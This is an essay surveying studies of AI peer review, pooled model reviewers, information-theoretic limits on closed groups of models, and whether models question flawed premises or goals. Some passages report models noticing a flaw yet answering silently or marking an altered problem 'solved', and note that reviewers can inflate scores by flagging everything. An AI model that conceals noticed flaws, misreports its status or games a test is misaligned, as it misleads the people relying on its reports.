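A pooled list differs from a vote because a single reviewer can add a fault to it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how much pooling helps. Working with Claude, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers, ranging from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about causes. Some errors were made by changing passages and others by deleting them, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Various versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

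| Reviewer | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All general models together | 91 | – |
| All systems together | 93 | – |

The pool caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best system had missed. Running the same general model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Refine.ink caught fewer errors than several cheaper models but added more to the best model's findings than any other system. A reviewer that finds errors the others miss can therefore be more useful in a pool than one with a higher score. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

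Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they catch. They differed enough for pooling to help a great deal, but they were far from independent. If the 11 systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, and all the errors had been equally hard to catch, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but every system missed the same seven.

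The longer list also takes more work to read. Those 11 systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many presumably repeat one another. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were justified. The papers already had faults of their own, so a comment that matches no planted error could still be right. The systems that commented most also tended to catch the most planted errors, and a reviewer can raise its score in a test like this by flagging everything.

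Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave 12 reviewer systems both the altered and the clean copy of each paper. Other models and mathematical software checked the faults reported in the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these were false, and most false alarms were complaints about mathematics. The count left out tentative claims of error, so an author would probably see a higher proportion of doubtful comments.

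One of the 12 systems, the researchers' own Skepthical, merges reports from several companies' models, checks calculations with software and reads the cited papers. It caught 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics, while the best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 61.3%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because Skepthical combines several models with several tools, these results cannot show how much the mixture of models contributed. The choice of a single model made a large difference, with three leading models about 50 percentage points apart on the same prompt.

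Pooling findings from several models may add less when the models are newer. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news article, describes a study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The researchers reused three clinical trial papers with planted errors from a 2008 study of 607 human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%. Nobody had told the reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped once they had found a good reason to reject the paper. The errors were flaws in method that medical researchers already recognise, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments.

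### Estimating what every reviewer missed

Litvak could tell that the pool had missed seven errors only because there was a list of all 100, which nobody has for an ordinary paper. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) work out what we can infer from the reviewers' findings about the errors they missed.

Their example is a conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers each nominate papers, and human experts read the 200 papers with at least one nomination and accept 120. Each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominated six that the third reviewer did not, and all three nominated the remaining 12.

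Of the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the second reviewer found 36, and the first had also found six of those, or one in six. The first reviewer also found 30 papers that the other two missed. If it found one in six of all the acceptable papers that the second and third both missed, there were 180 such papers, including 150 that none of the three reviewers nominated. In that case, the three reviewers together found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%.

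Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate of 150 missed papers is exact only if the reviewers find papers independently. If they tend to find the same papers, the first reviewer finds a smaller share of the papers that the second missed, and the true number missed is higher than 150. The estimate is therefore a minimum, unless the reviewers specialise in different kinds of paper.

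There is no corresponding maximum, because every reviewer may miss the same papers, and the overlap can't show how many. The nominations can't rule out that all 800 papers nobody nominated are acceptable, in which case the reviewers found only 13% of the acceptable papers. Agreement between models can't show whether they share a blind spot either. Chang and Zhang prove that if models judge an item only through some shared way of representing it, their outputs look the same whether that representation is sound or misleading.

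To find out what the reviewers missed, someone has to check papers outside the pool. In this example, experts could read a random sample of 192 of the 800 remaining papers and estimate the number missed to within about 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample does not grow with the number of reviewers. A fourth reviewer like the other three would add at most 30 acceptable papers and would reveal little about how many acceptable papers remained.

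Even this check depends on the experts' own assumptions, because Chang and Zhang define a relevant item as one that the expert would accept "under a fixed standard". If the experts undervalue a certain kind of work, they will undervalue it in the random sample too.

### Pooled AI reviews and human reviews

Planted errors test whether reviewers find the errors an experimenter thought of. Researchers can also compare the models' findings with what human reviewers wrote about real papers. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports on a preprint by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. The pooled reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings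 of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. This fits the debate experiments, in which models often came to agree whether or not they were right.

Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether each paper should be accepted. When the models read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison is biased towards the human reviews, since the people who made the original decisions had presumably read them. Still, it shows that models can all agree with each other and disagree with the people whose judgement they are meant to reproduce.

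How much these gaps matter depends on how good the human reviews were. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, each with three public reviews. The correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20. On a smaller sample, the correlation was 0.25 for a single human and a median of 0.35 for 20 AI models that estimated each paper's percentile. If human reviewers agree so little, matching two or three of them is a modest achievement, and a weakness that one human noted and eight models did not mention may not be a real weakness. Wei and colleagues also counted only the models' omissions, so the models got no credit for sound criticisms that no human had made.

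Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 human reviews with Claude's reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5 selected the AI review as better in every pair. Three former journal editors, who looked at ten pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

Yet the researchers worry that if everyone uses such reviews, papers could become more alike even as each author gets better advice, because AI tends towards conventional and majority views. Comparing reviews in pairs can't detect that effect, which appears only across many papers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, describes a related criticism that journals may make a discipline's dominant views permanent if they write their current standards into the prompts for AI reviewers. Adding more models to the panel would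 not remove that risk if every model received the same prompt.

### Omissions and faulty questions

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these statements, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

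Omissions are hard to find because no sentence in the paper is wrong. A reviewer has to know what a sound paper would contain and notice what is missing. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviews discussed a paper's disclosed limitations far more often than human reviews did. Reviewers that rely heavily on what a paper says about itself would probably do badly when the paper leaves something out.

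An error in how a problem is framed is often an omission. For example, a clinic's goal of minimising the average wait contains no false statement, but it leaves out what frail patients need. A reviewer that checks only what it is shown will miss omissions, and so will a pool of such reviewers.

However, psychologists already have conventions about what a paper should report, and Litvak drew on existing checklists to design the errors. By those standards, the seven omissions are errors within the frame. A developer could probably get reviewers to catch many of them by adding a rubric line that asks whether the authors say they reported every measure. Nobody can add such a line for an error of the frame until someone notices what is missing.

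Seven cases are also very few, and Litvak made them hard on purpose, turning to deletions because models had caught the first set of planted errors so easily. The paper does not give the total number of omissions. If 14 of the 100 errors were omissions, the pool missed half of them, but if 70 were, it missed only a tenth. The total also affects how surprising it is that all seven misses were omissions. If omissions were no harder to catch than other errors, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than 1% if they made up half of the planted errors, and about 20% if they made up four-fifths.

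No one checked all 100 errors by hand, so a few of the deletions may have done no real harm. A paper isn't necessarily bad because it lacks a statement about preregistration, for example. Every paper leaves out countless things, so a reviewer that asked about all of them would catch every omission but raise too many questions to be useful.

The Colombian law test shows faults in the questions more directly. All 15 models missed the same five of its 305 questions, and Manrique and colleagues traced three of the five to the questions themselves. One depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. A sixth question, which only one model answered correctly, had passed several stages of expert review even though it included the option "thirty percent (10%)".

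In these cases, all or nearly all of the models disagreed with the answer key, which led researchers to find faults in the questions. The models' answers did not report those faults, because the prompt told them to choose one of the four options. In the clinic, the reviewers' approval of the schedule would agree with the stated goal, so no such disagreement would give anyone a reason to look again.

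## Whether a closed group of models can add information

The clinic's reviewers approve the schedule because they all start from the same goal. There is a mathematical argument that no amount of discussion would let them find the fault if they form a *closed group*, which is a set of models that exchange messages but receive no new evidence after the start. On this argument, discussion can only rearrange or lose the information the models had at the beginning.

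### The data processing inequality

The argument uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles an even choice between two options. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that somebody produces Z from Y without any other access to X. According to the data processing inequality,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

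In words, no way of processing Y can yield more information about X than Y already contains.

Suppose a patient has an even chance of having an infection, and a test gives the right result 90% of the time. The result carries 0.53 bits of information about the infection. A receptionist then copies the result into the patient's notes, making an error 10% of the time. The notes are right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and carry only 0.32 bits. Copying the notes again can't make them more reliable, but a second test could.

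The inequality holds for any kind of processing. Unlike the martingale result about debate, it needs no assumptions about how models revise their beliefs.

### From one model to a group

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to groups. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context that a single model can read (including its own working), and M the messages that the members of a group write. Since they write M from C, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

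The argument also applies to error rates. A single model with the full context could write the group's messages itself and apply any rule for choosing an answer from them. It would then be wrong exactly as often as the group using that rule. It might also find a better rule. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the group's.

This proof assumes that the single model has the whole context and makes the best possible use of it, that the messages depend only on that context and chance, and that the group chooses its final answer from the messages alone. The last assumption doesn't fit the usual debate procedure, in which every model receives the question again in each round. A model that reads both C and M has as much information as one that reads C, so in theory such a group would tie with the single model. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues,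 2026) proves a related result, that a group can reproduce whatever a single model does if its members can pass on their full context.

Tran and Kiela also compared single models with groups on two sets of questions that require several facts to answer. They gave each system the same maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) for reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in percent across four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families.

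| Token limit | One model | Models in sequence | Debate | Judge picks from separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. With 1,000, the single model outscored every group, but with 10,000 its lead over debate was only 0.6 points. These results fit the theory but don't test it very closely, because the inequality doesn't include a token limit and can't predict the size of any gap.

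### Evidence that fades from round to round

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, follows the evidence through a series of steps. Let E be the evidence that a group receives about a claim, and let Oᵗ be the group's output after round t. If each round depends only on the one before, then

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

The group can lose information about the evidence in each round but can't regain it. Shin lists four conditions:

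1. All the models share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
2. The evidence appears only once, at the start.
3. Each round depends only on the previous round's output and the weights.
4. The system treats every member's output alike when it combines them.

Shin suggests that the same bound could apply to a single model's long chain of reasoning if the model never goes back to its source. But in many ordinary debates, every prompt repeats the evidence, which breaks the second condition, so the bound does not apply.

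The bound also concerns how much of the evidence the group's output preserves, which is different from whether its answer is right. In Shin's main experiment, GPT-4o judged 300 scientific claims, and each response was scored from 0 to 1 on how well the supplied evidence supported its statements. Shin acknowledges that this score doesn't directly measure mutual information. A single response averaged 0.349. The average fell to 0.308 when the model questioned its own reasoning without rereading the evidence, and was 0.343 when it checked each question against the evidence.

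Shin takes this difference as support for the theory. However, one form of debate scored only 0.213, far below closed self-questioning, so much of its loss probably came from how the models argued, not just from the lack of new evidence.

### Jurors who all see the same evidence

Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right, but only if the jurors' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that this condition is unrealistic in a courtroom because jurors share evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, additional jurors will all examine the same misleading evidence.

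In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They also assume that the jurors interpret that evidence independently, and that each juror is more likely than not to agree with an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the evidence without knowing the truth. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer would reach the wrong verdict.

As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) note that the model can also cover jurors who talk to one another, if their discussion counts as part of the shared evidence. Discussion might then change how often the evidence misleads, but the limit still applies.

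As a simplified example, suppose a shared frame makes every reviewer wrong in 15% of cases. In the other 85%, each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being right. A majority of nine reviewers is then right in about 90% of the cases where the frame is sound, and in about 77% of all cases (0.85 × 90%).

| Number of reviewers | Majority right if the frame never misleads | Majority right if the frame misleads everyone 15% of the time |
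|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 77% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
| Limit as the number grows | 100% | 85% |

Dietrich and List's own formula gives 78% for nine reviewers, because a reviewer who misreads misleading evidence can reach the right verdict by accident. Under either calculation, the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Improving the frame would raise accuracy more than enlarging the panel. If the frame misled reviewers only 5% of the time, a panel of nine would be right about 86% of the time, which a panel of any size could not achieve with the original frame.

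The shared evidence also limits how much anyone can learn from a unanimous vote. Suppose two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, and nine jurors who are each right 70% of the time all choose the same one. If their errors were independent, that verdict would have a 99.95% chance of being right. Under Dietrich and List's formula, if the shared evidence is misleading 15% of the time whichever verdict is correct, the chance is about 85%. Adding more jurors couldn't raise it above 85%, so even a very large unanimous jury couldn't satisfy a court that required 95%.

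### Knowledge that the prompt leaves out

These arguments limit a group to what it has at the start, so a lot depends on what we count. If we count only the prompt, the limit is too strict, because a model's output also depends on its weights. With P for the prompt and W for the weights, the inequality becomes

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; P, W)

A reviewer whose prompt mentions only waiting times still has what it learned about frail patients in training, so it could use that knowledge to object to the clinic's goal without contradicting any theorem.

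The information in the prompt, I(Y; P), includes everything an ideal reader could infer from it, including things its author did not write down. Suppose nine in ten clinics that ask for the shortest average wait would also want to protect their frailest patients if asked. A reader who knew this could object to the goal and be right 90% of the time, even though the prompt never mentions frailty.

Whether better reviewers could raise the 85% ceiling depends on which observers the frame would mislead. If it would mislead even an ideal observer, better reviewers can't help. But if it misleads only reviewers that take the goal literally, the evidence isn't misleading in Dietrich and List's sense, and a reviewer that interprets it better could raise the ceiling. The clinic's goal may well be an example of the second case, since a person who knew medicine would probably notice who always goes last.

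Shin's results offer some indirect support for the idea that models use knowledge from outside the evidence. One form of debate kept 88% of the single response's accuracy while its support score fell by 43%. Shin suggests that models often recall the right verdict from training, regardless of the evidence. The models might instead have used the evidence without mentioning it. Either way, the experiment concerned scientific facts, and a model that remembers facts won't necessarily apply what it knows about human purposes.

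### Models with different training

Ten copies of one model share the same weights, so the last nine bring no knowledge that the first lacks. A model with different training might. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two models, then

I(Y; P, W₁, W₂) = I(Y; P, W₁) + I(Y; W₂ | P, W₁)

The last term is the information about the answer that the second model's weights add once we have the prompt and the first model's weights. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the second model's weights add nothing new.

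Shin argues that mixing models may slow the loss of evidence but can't reverse it. This is right about the original evidence, but a second model can still contribute something it learned elsewhere.

Pieces of information that are useless separately can also settle a question when combined. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example that amounts to tossing three fair coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. Anyone who sees only one or two of the coins can only guess, but three people who each see a different coin can work out the answer by telling each other what they see.

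In practice, models may fail to pool their information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. Every copy received the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one. Together the copies had all the evidence, and a single copy that received all of it chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After debating, the five were right only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

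Every copy mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the problems. Debaters that received irrelevant messages from other problems did slightly better, at 24.8%, though they used more text. These were copies of one small model, with the differences written into their prompts, so larger models might share evidence better. The experiment still shows that a group can have the information it needs and fail to use it.

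Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. The correlation between the models' errors fell by 0.175, but accuracy under voting rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A second developer's model may therefore add new information, but a designer can't assume that it will improve the group's decisions.

### Information that takes work to extract

A model can also have all the information it needs and still not know the answer. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in the technical sense anyone who sees the number has all the information about them. Most people would need some time to find 89 and 97. A hint to try 89 adds no information about the factors, but it saves a lot of work.

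Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between models can't add information if all the models have the same context and none has private evidence. But the proof assumes an ideal reader, one that already draws everything it can from that context. Real models often do better with more computation, and exchanging criticism is one way to use it, so a critic can still help a model.

Tran and Kiela compared a single Gemini 2.5 Flash with several copies working in sequence. Only the sequence was right on 72 questions. In nine of these, the single model had written the right answer in its working and then given a different one, so a reviewer could have restored the right answer just by rereading the working. Only the single model was right on another 124 questions, and in 23 of these the sequence had found the right answer but lost it.

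The single model's advantage also depends on how well it can use its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, Qwen models working in sequence did clearly better than one model alone, but when they deleted 70% instead, the single model kept a small lead. Splitting up the work seems to help more when a model has to separate useful text from misleading text than when the useful text is missing.

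Yu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. When one model passes a summary to the next, it removes distracting text but may also remove something important. They write the gain from passing on a summary m instead of the full context M as

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ

Here H(M | m) is how much of the original context the summary leaves out, Δ is the useful information lost, and β is the weight given to that loss. They argue that β is larger for stronger models, which can cope with clutter and so gain less from a summary. Their 18 comparisons, on five sets of tasks with three sizes of model, broadly fit this pattern. But they infer β from a model's general ability instead of measuring it separately, so a developer couldn't use the formula to calculate the gain in advance.

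In the clinic, a scheduler might send its reviewers only the visit lengths of 10, 10, 10 and 40 minutes. These numbers are enough to check the average wait, but they don't show whether the fourth patient is frail or having a long routine procedure. If the scheduler included the patient's illnesses and medicines, the reviewers' medical knowledge would become useful.

Criticism may not be the best use of extra computation. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote among separate answers, using no more text, got 58.1%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

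Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined published comparisons between groups and single models. In 123 of them, the group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the group was no longer ahead when the single model could answer several times and the final answer was chosen by vote. Most of the studies in this review were already critical of groups, so that proportion may be lower in other studies.

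### What the inequality rules out

These objections show that reviewers can sometimes use relevant information that a written goal leaves out. But a closed group still can't have more information about the right answer than its prompt, its evidence and its members' weights contain together. Adding copies of the same model doesn't raise that limit, although it may help the group get closer to it. Adding a different model can raise the limit if its weights contain relevant information that the group lacks.

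At the clinic, reviewers with some medical knowledge and the patient's record could therefore flag the appointment as too late. But they can't infer how this clinic differs from others that would give them the same instructions.

Suppose two clinics give the same models the same prompt and the same list of patients. Only the first has a nurse who sees every patient with complex needs in the morning, so a late appointment with the doctor does no harm there. The reviewers have no information that distinguishes the clinics, so they are equally likely to approve the schedule at both. If that chance is 80%, they are right 80% of the time at the first clinic and 20% of the time at the second, an average of 50%. The average is the same for any chance of approval, and adding reviewers or letting them debate longer doesn't change it. A reviewer could ask whether the clinic has such a nurse, but someone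 who knows the clinic would have to answer.

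## Whether reviewers can question the goal they are given

A reviewer that asks whether the clinic has a nurse is checking whether the goal suits the clinic, as well as whether the schedule meets the goal. Researchers have tried several ways of getting models to question the goal, and many of their tests start with a simpler case, a question that contains a mistake.

### Problems with a false premise

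Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested whether models report mistakes in the problems people give them. They put flaws in mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to hard competition questions. One problem gives the share of a library's books that are in German as 10% and then as 20%. Other flaws were false conclusions drawn from the true statements, or errors in a half-finished solution that the model had to continue.

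Each of the 15 models responded to 1,200 flawed problems twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model judged whether each reply pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
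| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

These models could find most of the flaws but usually didn't mention them unless told to look. One problem gives two contradictory amounts for the yarn a girl uses: a quarter of a 364-yard skein, which is 91 yards, and 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 went over the contradiction repeatedly in its working, then settled on 182 and gave a total without telling the user that anything was wrong.

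All these rates come from flawed problems, so they can't show how often the instruction makes models object to sound ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports rates for both false and sound premises. With an ordinary prompt, a model contested none of the false premises in a set of questions. When the researchers told it to challenge premises, it contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones, for example by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. If one question in ten had a false premise, only about one in eight of its objections would be right. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, contested 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones, so its objections didn't help identify which premises were false.

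The researchers got better results by using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to choose which questions the model should challenge. The first model then challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. On the same assumption, a quarter of its objections would be right.

Models vary widely in how well they recognise false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an on-device model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, while three comparable models did so for 7–26%. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, found that models that read images also struggle with false premises, but that training helps them recognise these.

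A false suggestion does little harm if the model can check it. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which versions of a program satisfy a written rule. When researchers added a tentative wrong answer to 61 hard questions, it typically changed no more than two of a model's answers. A tentative right answer raised one Claude Sonnet model's accuracy from 67% to 97%.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

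Newer models are much better at rejecting a flawed problem without being warned. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads would lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that it sank by 2.84 mm.

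Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven. Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 valid ones (16 versus 19), but it rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and marked the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see what had happened, but a program that read only the status would record the original problem as solved.

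Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to look for flaws. The table shows how many problems of each kind each model handled correctly under the two formats, out of 30 pairs for the first three models and 16 for Sonnet 5.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
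|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The response format is part of the frame, and a small change to it let the models report faults in the rest of it. The change may also have led them to check more carefully, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned most of the flaws it missed earlier. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems after the change. The results also vary between runs. With the original format, Opus 5 rejected 12 impossible problems in this run, but 23, 26 and 29 in earlier ones.

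In all these tests, the flaw conflicts with something the model can check, such as another sentence, a known fact or the laws of mechanics. A goal of minimising the average wait doesn't conflict with anything. *RPCBench* (2026), a test built on requests for recommendations, defines a flawed premise more broadly, to include missing information and unsafe requests. It also scores the model's response, which can be to repair the request, ask for more information or refuse. For a doubtful goal, asking is probably best, because a model that repairs the goal by itself replaces the designers' assumption with its own.

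### Disagreement as a sign of faulty rules

Models can also reveal a fault in their rules without objecting to them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which models behave differently from one another, then checked whether faults in the written specification caused the differences.

They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests in which an assistant can't fully serve both values in a pair. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Adding versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

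Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale running from 0, for a reply that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. The researchers used the scales to score every reply on both values and defined disagreement as

D = max(standard deviation of the scores for value 1, standard deviation of the scores for value 2)

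A disagreement score of 1.5 or more counted as high. If six of the models scored 5 on a value and the other six scored 2, the disagreement score would be exactly 1.5. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed one available to the public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether each reply complied. A reply failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

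| Source of 1,000 sampled requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different replies to a request, at least one should follow the rules if that is possible. When all five fail, the rules may be at fault. The researchers found such cases by reading the requests. One rule requires models to assume that users have good intentions, while others require them to withhold risky information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone dangerous, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses.

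Cases where very different replies all pass can reveal gaps in the specification. When a user in danger wanted instructions for building a weapon, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested lawful ways to stay safe. The specification gave the judges no reason to prefer the more helpful replies.

This is good evidence that comparing models can uncover errors of the frame, although disagreement mainly shows people where to look. Even in the last row of the table, all five models failed on only about one request in twenty. Some requests may also be hard enough to cause both disagreement and failure even when the rules are good.

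Pairs of judges agreed on only 68–77% of replies. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the specification, which can show its writers what to clarify. For example, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 approved the reply because everything in the curriculum was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The writers could settle this by stating whether an omission can break the rule on accuracy.

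However, the method looks for disagreements between models, so it misses faults that affect them all in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers think this breaks the specification's rule about presenting any point of view, and they attribute it to a tension between that rule and the one on factual accuracy. Others may think the refusals were right.

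A developer could instead ask a model directly what is wrong with its rules. But Claude helps produce training material based on Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, and if it approved of the document, its approval could simply result from that training. An objection would be more informative because the training discourages objections, though training can also produce objections that have little to do with the document's quality. Another company's model would not have learned from the same constitution, but it might share some of Claude's assumptions.

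### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A system can also assume that its designers may not have written down exactly what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for robots. A robot's goal is usually a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. The paper's method treats the written formula as evidence about the formula the designer had in mind.

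In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind, so she writes a reward function that works well for those. The robot then comes across lava. Alice never gave lava a sensible score, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the situations they have in mind:

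P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice writes down, such as the penalty for each square of grass, and w\* is the set she really wants. M̃ is the setting she has in mind, ξ is a route the robot might take there if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) counts what the robot meets on the way. The expression in square brackets is the route's score under w\*, and E is the average of that score over the routes the robot might take. β reflects how good designers are at choosing formulas. They choose at random when β is zero and nearly always choose the best formula when it is large.

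The robot works out what Alice wants by multiplying this probability by the prior probability of each possible w\*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the designer knows the true reward function only implicitly, so the robot has to infer it.

Suppose the robot initially treats −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely scores for a square of lava. Alice's test maps contain no lava, so all three scores fit her formula equally well and the robot stays just as uncertain. The average score is zero, so a robot that went by the average would still drive across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case result, which leads it around the lava.

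In simulations, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the formula literally. It did less well when a classifier had first sorted each square into a known type of terrain, since some lava then looked like the target. Its caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold.

The same reasoning applies to the clinic's four patients. Suppose the manager who wrote the goal could have meant either that every patient's minutes of waiting count equally or that those of the patient with complex needs count six times as much.

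| Place of the patient with complex needs | Total wait if all minutes count equally | Total wait if that patient's minutes count six times |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 150 |
| Second | 120 | 170 |
| Third | 90 | 190 |
| Last | 60 | 210 |

If the manager had tried the goal only on days with ten-minute visits by healthy patients, both meanings would have produced the same schedules, and the scheduler would have no evidence favoring either meaning. If it guarded against the worst case, it would schedule the patient with complex needs first, because the total would then be at most 150, compared with 210 if that patient went last.

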